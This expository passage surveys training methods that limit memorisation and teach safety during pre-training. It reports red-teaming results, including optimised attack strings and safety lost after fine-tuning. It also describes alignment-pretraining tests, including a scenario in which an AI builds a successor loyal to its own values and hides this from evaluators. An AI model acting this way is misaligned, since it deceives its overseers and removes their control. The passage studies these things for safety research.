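$L$ on the right is the number of tokens in the passage. $G_i$ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and $|G|$ is the number of tokens that count towards the loss. As with Rathi and Radford's loss masking, the model still reads the skipped tokens but is not trained to predict them. When it starts to reproduce the passage, it has to guess each skipped token, and one wrong guess usually makes its output diverge from the original.

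Hans and colleagues choose which tokens to skip by calculating a hash of the $h$ tokens before each position. The hash is a number between 0 and 1 that looks random but is always the same for the same input, and they skip the token if the hash is below $1/k$. The same words therefore have the same gaps wherever they appear. This matters because, if the skipped tokens were picked afresh each time, a model that saw a passage often enough would eventually be trained on every token. Skipping every fourth token by position would also fail when two copies of a passage started at different points, because their gaps could differ and the model would learn from each copy the tokens skipped in the other.

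They used $h = 13$. A much smaller value would stop the model from learning common phrases. At $h = 7$, for instance, it might never learn to finish "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power". With a much larger value, tokens near the start of each document don't have enough preceding tokens to hash.

Suppose $k$ is 4, so that the program skips about one token in four. A 50-token passage then has about 12 tokens that the model has never practised. If it recalls the others perfectly and guesses each missing one with probability one half, the chance of an exact recital is

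$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{12} = \frac{1}{4{,}096}$$

The missing tokens may be much easier to guess in real text. Many follow from grammar, from a name used earlier or from a stock phrase, and the model learns to predict those from the rest of its training data. If it guesses each missing token with probability 0.95, the chance of getting all 12 right rises to $0.95^{12}$, or 54%. Hans and colleagues make a similar calculation with every third token skipped. The chance of reciting 256 tokens falls from 77.4% to 1.06%, but for 16 tokens it falls only from 98.4% to 75.3%. The method therefore protects long or unusually worded passages far better than short or formulaic ones.

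Their experiments support this for long passages. They trained Llama 2 7B for 100 epochs on 100 Wikipedia articles, and it memorised 84 of them with the ordinary loss and none with the goldfish loss. In a more realistic test, they trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, including 2,000 Wikipedia passages repeated 50 times each. With $k$ at 3 or 4, the models reproduced these passages about as poorly as a model that had never seen them. When the $k=4$ model diverged from a passage, its first error was at a skipped token in 81% of cases, which is good evidence for the explanation.

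Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. The model learns from fewer of the tokens it reads, so at $k=4$ it has to read 26.7 billion to learn from 20 billion. The method also does little to hide whether a document was in the training data. One membership test identified more than 60% of the training passages while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of other passages. An attacker who searches through many possible continuations can sometimes recover the tokens the model didn't learn from, particularly when $k$ is large.

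### Goldfish loss in the Apertus models

*Apertus* (2025) describes two open models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, that the Swiss AI Initiative pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens using the goldfish loss throughout. The developers excluded only 2% of tokens from the loss, selecting them by a hash of the preceding 50 tokens.

To test for memorisation, the researchers inserted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, into the training data between 1 and 128 times. They then gave the trained models up to 5,000 tokens of a passage and compared the models' next 500 tokens with the original, using Rouge-L. Rouge-L runs from 0 to 1 and measures the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Both models averaged about 0.18 regardless of how often a passage had appeared in the training data, the same score as on passages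 they had never seen.

The models' longest exact match averaged only about 1% of the 500 tokens, even though a 2% skip rate leaves many short stretches intact for them to learn. At that rate, a 50-token passage has one skipped token on average, and about 36% of such passages have none. Either an occasional gap also weakens recall of the text around it, or 128 copies among 15 trillion tokens were too few for the models to memorise much even without skipping. Settling this would require training a second model of the same size on the same data with the ordinary loss.

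The best available substitute is *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), which reports the experiments behind the choice of settings. After 128 exposures, an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters scored above 0.95 on most test passages. Models trained with the goldfish loss scored below 0.4 and did about as well on general benchmarks.

Apertus still memorised some texts. Of 10,672 test passages, 22 scored 0.7 or higher, and all 22 came from famous works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems and the US Constitution. The training data contained many copies of these works, often with different line breaks. A single extra line-break token changes the hash at each of the next 50 positions, so the model was trained on tokens in one copy that were skipped in another.

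Hans and colleagues had warned of this and advised developers to standardise the text before hashing. The 50-token window probably made the problem worse. The inserted passages had a line break about every 21 tokens, so every window contained at least two, whereas many 13-token windows would have contained none. The works that people have copied in the most formats are the most at risk of recitation, and the variety of formats also makes them hard to deduplicate.

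### Differential privacy

None of this amounts to a guarantee. Differential privacy provides one, by limiting how much any single unit of text can affect the finished model. Let $A$ be the training procedure, which involves chance, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two training sets that differ in one unit. Training is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S]+\delta$$

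and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ exchanged. The inequality has the same form as the one that Zhang and colleagues use for unlearning, but here it compares two training runs. A smaller $\epsilon$ keeps the two runs closer together, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceeding that limit.

Developers achieve this by changing each training step:

1. Draw a random batch and calculate a separate gradient $g_i$ for each unit of text in it.
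2. Clip the gradients, which means scaling down any that is longer than a limit $C$.
3. Add the clipped gradients together, add random noise $z$ in proportion to $C$, and divide by the expected batch size $B$.

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_i g_i\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right) + \sigma C z\right)$$

Clipping limits how much one unit can contribute, and the noise hides most of the remaining contribution. The program adds noise once per batch, so a larger batch makes the noise smaller relative to the useful signal.

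*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model with 1 billion parameters, which was at the time the largest open-weight model trained with differential privacy from the start. Training took 100,000 steps, each using about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. That is some 530 million tokens per step, about 16 times as many as the largest K2-Horizon model used. The privacy guarantee has $\epsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1\times10^{-10}$.

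Suppose a model trained without a sequence would have a one in $10^{20}$ chance of reciting it in response to some prompt. If the sequence is in the training data, the chance is at most $e^2$ (about 7.4) times as high, plus $\delta$. This upper limit is about one in 9 billion, nearly all of it from $\delta$. Both probabilities account for the randomness of training and generation.

The guarantee applies to a single 1,024-token sequence, as cut and packed for training, not to a document, an author or a fact. A long article fills several sequences, each with its own guarantee. Identical sequences also count as separate units, and VaultGemma's developers sampled some documents up to seven times. For a text in seven sequences, the general rule for groups multiplies $\epsilon$ by seven, and the permitted ratio becomes $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million. The real effect may be far smaller, but a bound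 this loose guarantees almost nothing. Differential privacy therefore works best on deduplicated text, and it gives little protection to a phone number that appears on hundreds of pages.

VaultGemma's developers prompted it with 50-token openings from about a million training passages and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 tokens. They found no recitation, even when they allowed differences of up to 10%. Every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had recited some text, though newer versions recited less than older ones.

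The resulting model is much weaker. The table compares VaultGemma with an ordinary Gemma model of the same size and with GPT-2, released in 2019. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, HellaSwag involves choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, and TriviaQA tests general knowledge.

| Model | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 51.8 | 39.1 | 11.2 |
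| Gemma 3 1B | 71.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 51.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

The developers put the gap at roughly five years of progress. The largest relative loss is on TriviaQA, which is expected because the training procedure treats a fact that appears in only a few documents much like a private detail. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the factual accuracy of text that the same three models wrote. On AI topics, VaultGemma averaged 43%, compared with 52% for Gemma 3 and 28% for GPT-2. On science it scored 39.5%, barely above GPT-2's 39.1%.

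A developer could avoid most of this loss by applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning. This protects the fine-tuning data but leaves the pre-training corpus, which contains nearly all of the text, unprotected. VaultGemma's developers warn that calling such a model private creates a false sense of security.

### Memorisation sinks

Developers often repeat good material on purpose when they have little of it, and deduplication loses the benefit of that repetition. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) tried to keep the benefit and remove the memorised wording afterwards. Their method is the forerunner of the one that makes single Wikipedia articles removable. Both methods give each text its own combination of sinks, but in the earlier one the developer deletes all the sinks before using the model.

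The researchers had first tried confining repeated text to its own neurons with a form of gradient routing, but the model's general performance suffered. The remaining neurons learned nothing from the repeated text and came to depend on the neurons that the researchers later removed. With sinks, the shared neurons learn from every text, and they depend less on any particular sink because each is usually off.

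In a small experiment, the researchers trained a model on 20,000 children's stories, plus another 100 repeated 128 times each. They reserved 30% of the neurons in each MLP as sinks. An ordinary model reached almost zero loss on the repeated stories. After the researchers removed the sinks, the new model's loss on those stories was about two-thirds of the loss expected from a model that had not memorised them. On unseen stories, it did about as well as the ordinary model and better than one trained without the repeated stories.

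Ghosal and colleagues then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on web text mixed with repeated stories. Removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on the repeated stories and the loss on new ones. The models performed at least as well on new stories as models trained on deduplicated data. These results are measurements of loss, and the researchers have not yet tested whether someone could still extract the repeated text from such a model.

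The method also needs labels showing which texts are copies of each other, because a story collects in its sinks only if every copy switches on the same ones. It still worked when up to 10% of the repetitions were mislabelled, but worked poorly at 50%. Producing these labels for a web corpus is much the same task as finding near-duplicates, and a developer who can do that well could delete the copies instead. Sinks are therefore most attractive for material that the developer repeats deliberately and can label without searching.

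### Blocking and unlearning after training

The simplest fix after training leaves the model unchanged and checks its output. The system stores the word sequences it must not reproduce in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure for quickly checking whether a sequence is probably on the list. When the model is about to complete a listed sequence, the system makes it choose a different token. Ippolito and others, who proposed this check in 2022, warned in their paper's title that preventing verbatim memorisation "gives a false sense of privacy", and Hans and colleagues note that the check misses near-duplicates. A company can add new texts to the list at any time without retraining. However, the memorised text stays in the model's weights, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter.

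Unlearning a passage is meant to remove it from the weights. Ghosal and colleagues argue that this is hard because a model memorises ordinary prose with the same machinery it uses to write, a problem that better algorithms may not overcome. They compared a model that had memorised 100 ordinary stories with one that had memorised random strings of tokens attached to stories. They then used two existing methods to find the neurons responsible and switch them off. With the more precise method, removing the random strings did little harm to the model. The ordinary stories were harder to remove, and removing them did more damage to the model's general ability.

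They also prove that, in a simplified linear network, training does not find a solution that stores memorised text separately, even when such a solution exists. Training favours small changes to the weights, and reusing what the network has already learned about language takes a smaller change than storing a passage from scratch.

The proof and experiments cast doubt on tests that use random strings as stand-ins for private data, because random strings are the easiest kind of text to remove. They do not show that clean removal is impossible, since the proof covers a far simpler system than a language model and the experiments used small models and only two removal methods.

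Hans and colleagues propose preventing memorisation during training and keeping unlearning for "last-mile touchups". A developer who discovers after release that a model reproduces somebody's medical history can only use the later fixes. If the model runs on the company's own servers, a filter can block the text the same day, while the developer works on removing it from the next version.

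## Teaching safe behaviour during pre-training

To decline cruel requests, a model has to recognise cruelty and have the habit of refusing it, so a developer cannot produce this behaviour just by removing text from the training data. Developers usually teach the habit in post-training, but it is easily lost. Several research groups have tried to teach it during pre-training instead, by scoring the text for harm and changing what the model learns from the most harmful text.

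### Control tokens for good and bad text

An early comparison used very small models. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. An automatic scorer rated every sentence for toxicity, meaning rude or insulting language. In separate experiments, other scorers looked for personal details such as phone numbers, and for breaches of the style guide for Python code. The researchers compared ordinary training with five ways of using the scores:

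| Method | What happens to badly scored text |
|---|---|
| Filtering | The developer leaves out documents with a low average score |
| Conditional training | The model learns it, but after a marker for "bad" |
| Unlikelihood training | Training lowers the probability of its tokens |
| Reward-weighted regression | It counts for less in the loss |
| Advantage-weighted regression | It counts for less if it scored worse than the model expected |

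Conditional training puts a control token before each sentence, one for good text and another for bad. If $c^i$ is the control token for sentence $x^i$, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(c^i, x^i \mid c^1, x^1, \dots, c^{i-1}, x^{i-1})$$

The model is trained with ordinary next-token prediction on labelled text. It still learns facts and grammar from the bad sentences, but it also learns which label goes with them. When people use the model, the developer starts its output with the "good" token, and the model continues with the kind of text that usually follows that token.

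The average toxicity of the models' writing, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with conditional training. The conditionally trained model was also slightly better than the ordinary one at predicting the last word of a passage. Filtering was the best or second-best method for reducing unwanted text in all three experiments, but in those on personal details and code it reduced general ability more than any other method.

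Korbak and colleagues then tested whether starting late would work as well. They switched ordinary models to conditional training after 50% or 90% of the data. For personal details, the score was 0.0013 with conditional training throughout, 0.0018 when it covered the last half and 0.0023 when it covered the last tenth. Even a tenth is much more than the fine-tuning runs they cite, which used at most 1.6% of the training budget.

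The same scorers labelled the training text and graded the results, so some of the improvement may reflect bad text that the scorers failed to detect. None of the methods withstood attacks by another language model, which wrote prompts designed to bring out bad text. Every model's output got worse over ten rounds, with no sign of levelling off. The models were also too small to show much about refusing requests. The experiments are best read as early evidence that a model can learn from bad text without imitating it.

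### Safety Pretraining

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, took the idea to a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens, and did much more to the text than label it:

1. **Score the documents.** GPT-4o-mini rated about 10,000 web documents for harm from 0 to 5. Two cheaper models then scored the corpus, and each document received the higher of their two scores.
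2. **Rewrite the milder ones.** A language model turned documents with scores of 1 to 3 into lectures, podcasts, conversations and other formats that explain why the material is sensitive.
3. **Add refusals.** Documents with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one person asks for something harmful and the other politely declines and explains why.
4. **Add moral education.** The same dialogues also became articles about the ethics of the request.
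5. **Tag harmful text.** The researchers inserted a special token at random positions in harmful text, amounting to 5% of its length, and never in safe text.
6. **Steer the output.** A search procedure avoids continuations that the model associates with the tag.

Rewriting is meant to keep the facts. For example, one web page offered a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with a photograph caption and no comment. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture, and a parent explains what lynching was and why people did it. Scoring proved difficult. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models the researchers tried as a scorer, gave a 4 to an article about robotic sunglasses whose author had joked about a glowing ball in the sky. The reason given in its output was "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure".

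The steering method, Safe Beam Search, keeps several candidate continuations at every step. It checks how probable the harm tag would be as the next token after each candidate, discards the half for which the tag is most probable, and keeps the most likely of the rest. However, anyone who downloads the model can generate text without this check.

Researchers usually measure this kind of safety with the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which a model complies. For base models, Maini and colleagues used the openings of harmful passages. The ordinary base model completed 44% of them and the safety-pretrained one 11%. After instruction tuning that included refusals, every model's rate was close to zero, and a developer who stopped testing there would have seen no benefit from the extra work. The difference returned after benign fine-tuning on GSM8K, a collection of school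 mathematics problems:

| Pre-training data | Attack success after mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus harm tags | about 8% |

Tags added only during instruction tuning left the rate at about 30%, which supports the case for starting early. The changes had a negligible effect on general ability. The model with every change except the tags averaged 42.9% on nine standard tests, compared with 42.8% for the raw-data model. Because the researchers added the changes in a fixed order, the table does not isolate the effect of moral education or refusals. The experiment also covers only accidental loss of the safeguard, since nobody was trying to remove it.

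### When the safety data should begin

Maini and colleagues changed the data from the first step of training. Sam and colleagues, an overlapping team, kept the model size, the 600 billion tokens and the kinds of safety data the same, but varied when they introduced the safety data. One model received it from the beginning. Two others trained only on safe documents for the first 20% or 60% of the tokens, and a fourth did so throughout.

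No starting point was best in every test. Ordinary generation here means drawing each token at random from the model's ten most probable choices.

| Test | Safest start with ordinary generation | Safest start with Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | about 20% | 0% |
| Prompts with an optimised attack string | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

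Most of this pattern makes sense given what each generation method relies on. Safe Beam Search needs the tag to be an accurate warning of harmful text, and a model trained on tagged text from the first step has the longest time to learn what the tag means. In support of this, Sam and colleagues found that a simple classifier reading the last layer's activations separated safe from harmful text most cleanly in models that had seen tags from the start.

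Ordinary generation has no signal to flag unsafe text, so safety depends on what the model tends to write. Sam and colleagues hypothesise that a model benefits from learning language and general facts first, and that safety data introduced too early teaches it shallow rules. This hypothesis does not explain why a delayed start also helped Safe Beam Search against optimised attack strings.

Starting later also reduced the amount of safety data, so the experiment changed both timing and quantity. The researchers reply that quantity cannot fully explain the results, because more safety data did not consistently make the models safer. But if extra data helps and an early start hurts, an intermediate start would be best even if both effects were small. A cleaner test would hold the amount of safety data fixed and vary only when it appears in training. For now, a developer can conclude that starting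 at 20% is reasonable for ordinary generation, and that tags should be included from the beginning if the product will use them.

The safe-only base model was the least safe of the four with ordinary generation, even though its training data contained nothing harmful. A base model continues whatever text it is given. The safe-only model had learned enough about English and the world to continue a harmful opening, but it had not been trained on any passages in which somebody declines such a request or explains what is wrong with it. The raw-data model of Maini and colleagues had no added refusals either, yet it was slightly safer than their safe-only model. Training on some harmful text may therefore help in itself, although a difference of five percentage points is weak evidence for that.

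### Passing safety on to other models

Few developers will repeat pre-training to get a safer model. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that already has this kind of safety can teach it to ordinary models. Their teacher was SafeLM, the 1.7-billion-parameter model that Maini and colleagues released, and the first student was SmolLM2, an ordinary model of the same size and design.

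In the usual form of distillation, the student learns from text that the teacher writes. Here the student writes its own answer $y$ to a prompt, and the teacher gives its probabilities for each next token along the way. If $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities at position $t$, training minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim \text{student}}\left[\sum_t \sum_v p_t(v)\log\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}\right]$$

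where $v$ runs over the student's most probable tokens. The approach is called on-policy distillation. Its advantage is that the student gets corrected on its own mistakes. If it has begun to answer a harmful request, the teacher's probabilities indicate how to back out from that point, and a safe teacher's own answers would rarely contain such a beginning. To protect the student's other abilities, the researchers gave this loss a weight of 0.7 and ordinary instruction training a weight of 0.3.

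All the models in the table below went through the same kind of safety post-training. The attack success rates are averages over four sets of harmful requests.

| Model | Before mathematics fine-tuning | After | Average on four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| Ordinary model | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| Student taught on the teacher's answers | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
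| Student taught on its own answers | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |

When the teacher was an ordinary model with safety post-training, the student's rate rose to 15.8% after fine-tuning, even with on-policy distillation. The method therefore seems to need both the right kind of teacher and on-policy distillation. It also worked on larger models from another family, though less well. After fine-tuning, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters complied with 11.6% of the requests, compared with 18.7% without the distillation. A model with 8 billion parameters complied with 11.9%, compared with 16.7%.

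The protection weakens when the new training data includes harmful examples. Shang and colleagues replaced part of the mathematics data with harmful questions and answers, and used a different set of test requests. With 10% harmful data, the student complied with 51.0% of the test requests and the ordinary model with 57.4%. From 20% upwards, the student had no advantage. The teacher complied less often than the student, at 23.2% with 20% harmful data and 40.8% with 40%, so the student inherits only part of what the teacher learned in pre-training.

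Shang and colleagues attribute the teacher's poor general scores to safety pre-training, but a likelier reason is that the released SmolLM2 trained on far more text. In the earlier experiment, the raw-data model of Maini and colleagues averaged 27.7% on the same four tests, no better than the safe model. The ordinary model and the teacher therefore differ in more than safety, so the original comparison, in which both models had the same training budget, is better evidence for the benefit of safety pre-training. The attack rates are also hard to compare between the two papers. After mathematics fine-tuning, an ordinary model complied with 38.8% of requests in one paper and 14.2% in the other.

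The researchers also tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr by distilling the filtered model of O'Brien and colleagues into it. Zephyr's score on WMDP biology in the cloze format was 31.3% after distillation and 32.0% after further training on mathematics. With RMU instead of distillation, the score rose from 28.1% to 36.3% after the mathematics training. Distillation therefore improved resistance to benign fine-tuning, but the researchers did not test further training on biology, which an attacker would use. Zephyr also started with the knowledge in its weights, and in the Korean experiment a model distilled in this way relearned the language quickly, whereas a fresh network did not.

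### The case for keeping toxic text

Filtering out offensive text may be a mistake if a model needs some knowledge of harm. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pre-trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently selected data. For some, they removed documents that scored above a threshold on Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier. These models generated text that was less toxic, but they were worse at recognising toxic text, even after fine-tuning on that task.

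The models also became worse at answering questions. Removing the most toxic 14% of documents lowered the average score on question-answering tests by 1.2%, and removing 39% lowered it by 2.7%. Longpre and colleagues point out that some of the loss may come from having less text. However, removing the 8% of documents with the *lowest* toxicity scores raised the average by 1.7% and produced the models that were best at recognising toxic language. This may be partly because toxic text can be well written. In one of the two corpora the researchers studied, books were among the best-written documents and also the most toxic.

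Li, Chen and colleagues go further in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) and argue for adding toxic text on purpose. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text, about 20 billion tokens, and added text from 4chan, an online forum notorious for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from zero to 25%.

Their reasoning starts from the fact that a network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. If each concept corresponds to a direction, some directions must overlap. For a concept $i$ with direction $v_i$, a vector of length 1, they define entanglement as the largest overlap with any other concept:

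$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

A value of 0 means that the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means that it coincides with another. If toxicity shared much of its direction with medical words for parts of the body, pushing the model away from toxicity would also make it worse at medicine. In a toy network with 12 features and four dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it. They expected more toxic text to have the same effect on toxicity in a language model.

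For the real models, Li and colleagues relied on less direct evidence. Simple classifiers that read a model's attention heads identified toxic text about one percentage point more accurately in the model trained on 25% 4chan data than in the one trained on clean data, and more of the heads gave especially accurate results. Li and colleagues then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One of them, steering, shifts the activations of 30 attention heads away from the toxic direction as the model generates text. In the table, toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and the loss on ordinary web text measures the damage to general ability.

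| Correction | Clean data: toxicity | Clean data: loss | 10% 4chan: toxicity | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

The model trained partly on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model without correction, but less toxic after each correction. Weak steering is the most persuasive case, because it brought toxicity to less than half the clean model's level at almost the same loss. Strong steering nearly eliminated toxic output but seriously damaged the model, raising its loss from 2.62 to 3.23. The benefit of steering peaked when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan, and Li and colleagues advise developers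 to find the best proportion for their own models by experiment.

They also compared steering with a method related to conditional training, in which the developer adds a toxicity label to each training document. Training on clean data with these labels reduced toxicity to 19.0 or 22.0, depending on the form of the label, with a loss of about 2.7. The 4chan model with weak steering did slightly better on both measures. Against prompts with an optimised attack string, training on 4chan data had a modest benefit. Strong steering reduced the attack's success rate to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model, a difference of 15 prompts out of 200.

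This approach could suit a company that runs its own model, because the company can make sure the correction is always on. It is much riskier for open weights, because anyone who downloads the model can switch off the steering, which leaves it more toxic than if the developer had done nothing. Maini and colleagues also think a model should encounter harmful material, but they rewrite or tag most of it, which makes the base model safer. Their approach is therefore the better choice for a model whose weights will be public.

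### Why offensive language is unlike hazardous knowledge

The results on toxic text seem to conflict with those on dangerous biology, where filtering removed the unwanted knowledge with few side effects. The results differ partly because a model usually cannot supply a laboratory protocol it has not been trained on, whereas an insult is made up of common words and ordinary grammar. A model trained only on polite prose still learns the word "pig" and how to call a person something, so it can combine them into an insult.

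The consequences of ignorance also differ. A model that doesn't know virology gives a wrong answer, which is safe, but a model that has never seen a racist euphemism may repeat it or help somebody spread it. It also can't learn to refuse abuse by recognising unfamiliar words, which is how Rathi and Radford's filtered model learned to refuse medical questions.

Some of the apparent conflict comes from the tests. WMDP measures how many questions a model answers correctly, while the attack success rate measures how often it is willing to help, so a judge could record a successful attack even when the instructions are nonsense. Sam and colleagues describe their safe-only model as equivalent to the kind of filtering O'Brien and colleagues did. But Sam and colleagues removed all sorts of harmful text and measured compliance, while O'Brien and colleagues removed text about one branch of biology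 and measured knowledge, so the two results don't contradict each other.

Toxicity is different from compliance with harmful requests. A polite phishing email, for example, would pass a toxicity classifier but count as a harmful reply. Filtering made the small models of Korbak and colleagues less toxic, even under attack, while training on only safe data made the models of Maini and colleagues more compliant with such requests. Developers can therefore filter out detailed weapons knowledge but keep most descriptions of cruelty and prejudice, with context or tags.

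### Whom the filters remove

Filters for offensive material also remove more text and images about some groups of people than others. In 2022 OpenAI reported that filtering violent and sexual images out of the training data for DALL·E 2, its image generator, reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. When asked for pictures of "a ceo", a test model trained on unfiltered data produced more images of men than women, and one trained on filtered data produced images of almost only men.

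OpenAI suspected two causes: the original images showed women in sexualised ways more often than men, and the classifiers were themselves biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* gives similar reasons for a later model. OpenAI also made the filters strict on purpose, reasoning that it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget something it has learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

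Its remedy was to give more weight to the kinds of image that the filters had thinned out. A classifier estimated whether each remaining image $x$ came from the original or the filtered dataset, and training multiplied the loss on that image by

$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{original}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

If the classifier gave a probability of 0.8 that an example came from the original dataset, the example's weight was 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4. The changes in the frequency of "woman" and "man" then shrank to about 1%. But weighting can only amplify the data that is left, so it would not help with a group that a filter had removed completely.

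Text filters have similar effects. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on samples of web pages and counted how many mentions of well-known people each one removed. One filter, a list of banned words that developers have used for pre-training data, removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. For people from formerly colonised countries and minorities, it removed 3.0% of the mentions of women and 1.6% of those of men. Three toxicity classifiers removed less than 1% of the mentions of any group, and two of them removed clearly more mentions of women than of men.

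Part of this reflects the subject matter. Among Western women, the filters most often removed text about pornographic actors, and a developer may well want less of it. Other removals were mistakes. For example, a second word list, based on a database of hate speech, often matched the phrase "married to".

Quality filters that keep pages resembling Wikipedia or pages that Reddit users recommend had the opposite bias and removed more mentions of men. They could not replace a safety filter, because the Wikipedia version kept about nine in ten of the sentences that the other filters had flagged as harmful, and the Reddit version kept about seven in ten. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) found that a common quality filter for images was more likely to exclude material related to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men.

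Stranisci and Hardmeier counted mentions and did not train models, so their figures do not show how much a language model's behaviour would change. They could also count only people famous enough to have an entry in a public database. But the check is quick. OpenAI needed only a few minutes to count keywords in hundreds of millions of captions before and after filtering, and a developer can do the same with text before committing to months of pre-training.

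## Changing what the model reads about AI systems

Much of the training text about AI systems shows them behaving badly. Many novels and films feature murderous computers, and safety researchers have published detailed accounts of how a future system might deceive its developers or resist shutdown. A language model learns to predict this text. If a developer then tells it to answer as an AI assistant, it may behave as AIs in its training data usually do. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. A model is misaligned if it acts on aims its developers would not want, for example by deceiving them or seeking power.

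If the hypothesis is right, a developer could make a model safer by removing such text or adding text about AI that behaves well. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Alignment Pretraining*.

### Training on good and bad examples of AI

The researchers compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and another 50 billion in midtraining. The baseline was trained on ordinary text and shared its pre-training with the unfiltered model of O'Brien and colleagues. For a second model, the researchers used a keyword list to remove text about AI. They removed any document that contained a term such as "HAL 9000" or "Anthropic", or that combined a word such as "robot" with one such as "kills" or "dangerous". The list was deliberately broad and flagged 9.3% of the pre-training data, including part of a podcast transcript that mostly advertised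 a course on making business contacts.

Two more models read the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. In one model's documents the AIs behaved well, and in the other's they behaved badly. Tice and colleagues produced the documents and the test questions together:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 read blog posts, essays and podcast transcripts about AI safety and wrote 2,671 questions. Each describes a situation and offers two actions, one aligned and one misaligned.
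2. For each question, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation takes the aligned action, and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. They imitated research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries, and explained why the AI rejected the alternative.
3. Claude wrote another 1,503 questions from a textbook on AI safety. The researchers made no documents for these, so that they could test whether the effect reached other situations.

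In one question, based on the scenario *AI 2027*, the model has to design its successor. It can make the successor loyal to the goals its developers specified, or make it loyal to the model's own values and hide this from evaluators.

The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. Some models received the synthetic documents only in midtraining, and others in a short extra stage at the very end.

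| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions, after post-training | Textbook questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Negative documents throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Negative, midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 45% | 38% |
| Negative, at the very end | 74% | 68% | 46% | 39% |
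| Positive documents throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Positive, midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 24% | 22% |
| Positive, at the very end | 1% | 1% | 15% | 13% |

Before post-training, filtering lowered the rate on the article questions from 45% to 31%, and positive documents lowered it to 9%. Both also lowered the rate on the textbook questions. Negative documents throughout training raised the rate to 51% on the article questions but had no effect on the textbook questions.

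Guessing between two options gives 50%, so the baseline's 45% is close to chance, and a rise to 51% is weak evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment. Adding negative documents at the very end gives stronger evidence, because it raised the rate to 74% with only about a tenth as many added tokens.

The textbook questions are also an easier test than they appear, because Claude wrote both sets of questions in the same format and about much the same dangers. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The fiction worked much less well, and they suggest that the main documents may have worked better because they resemble the questions.

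### What survived later training

All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, followed by DPO. The model trained on positive documents throughout still did best, choosing the misaligned action on 13% of the article questions, compared with 35% for the baseline. When the prompt described the model as helpful, honest and harmless, the figures were 9% and 34%.

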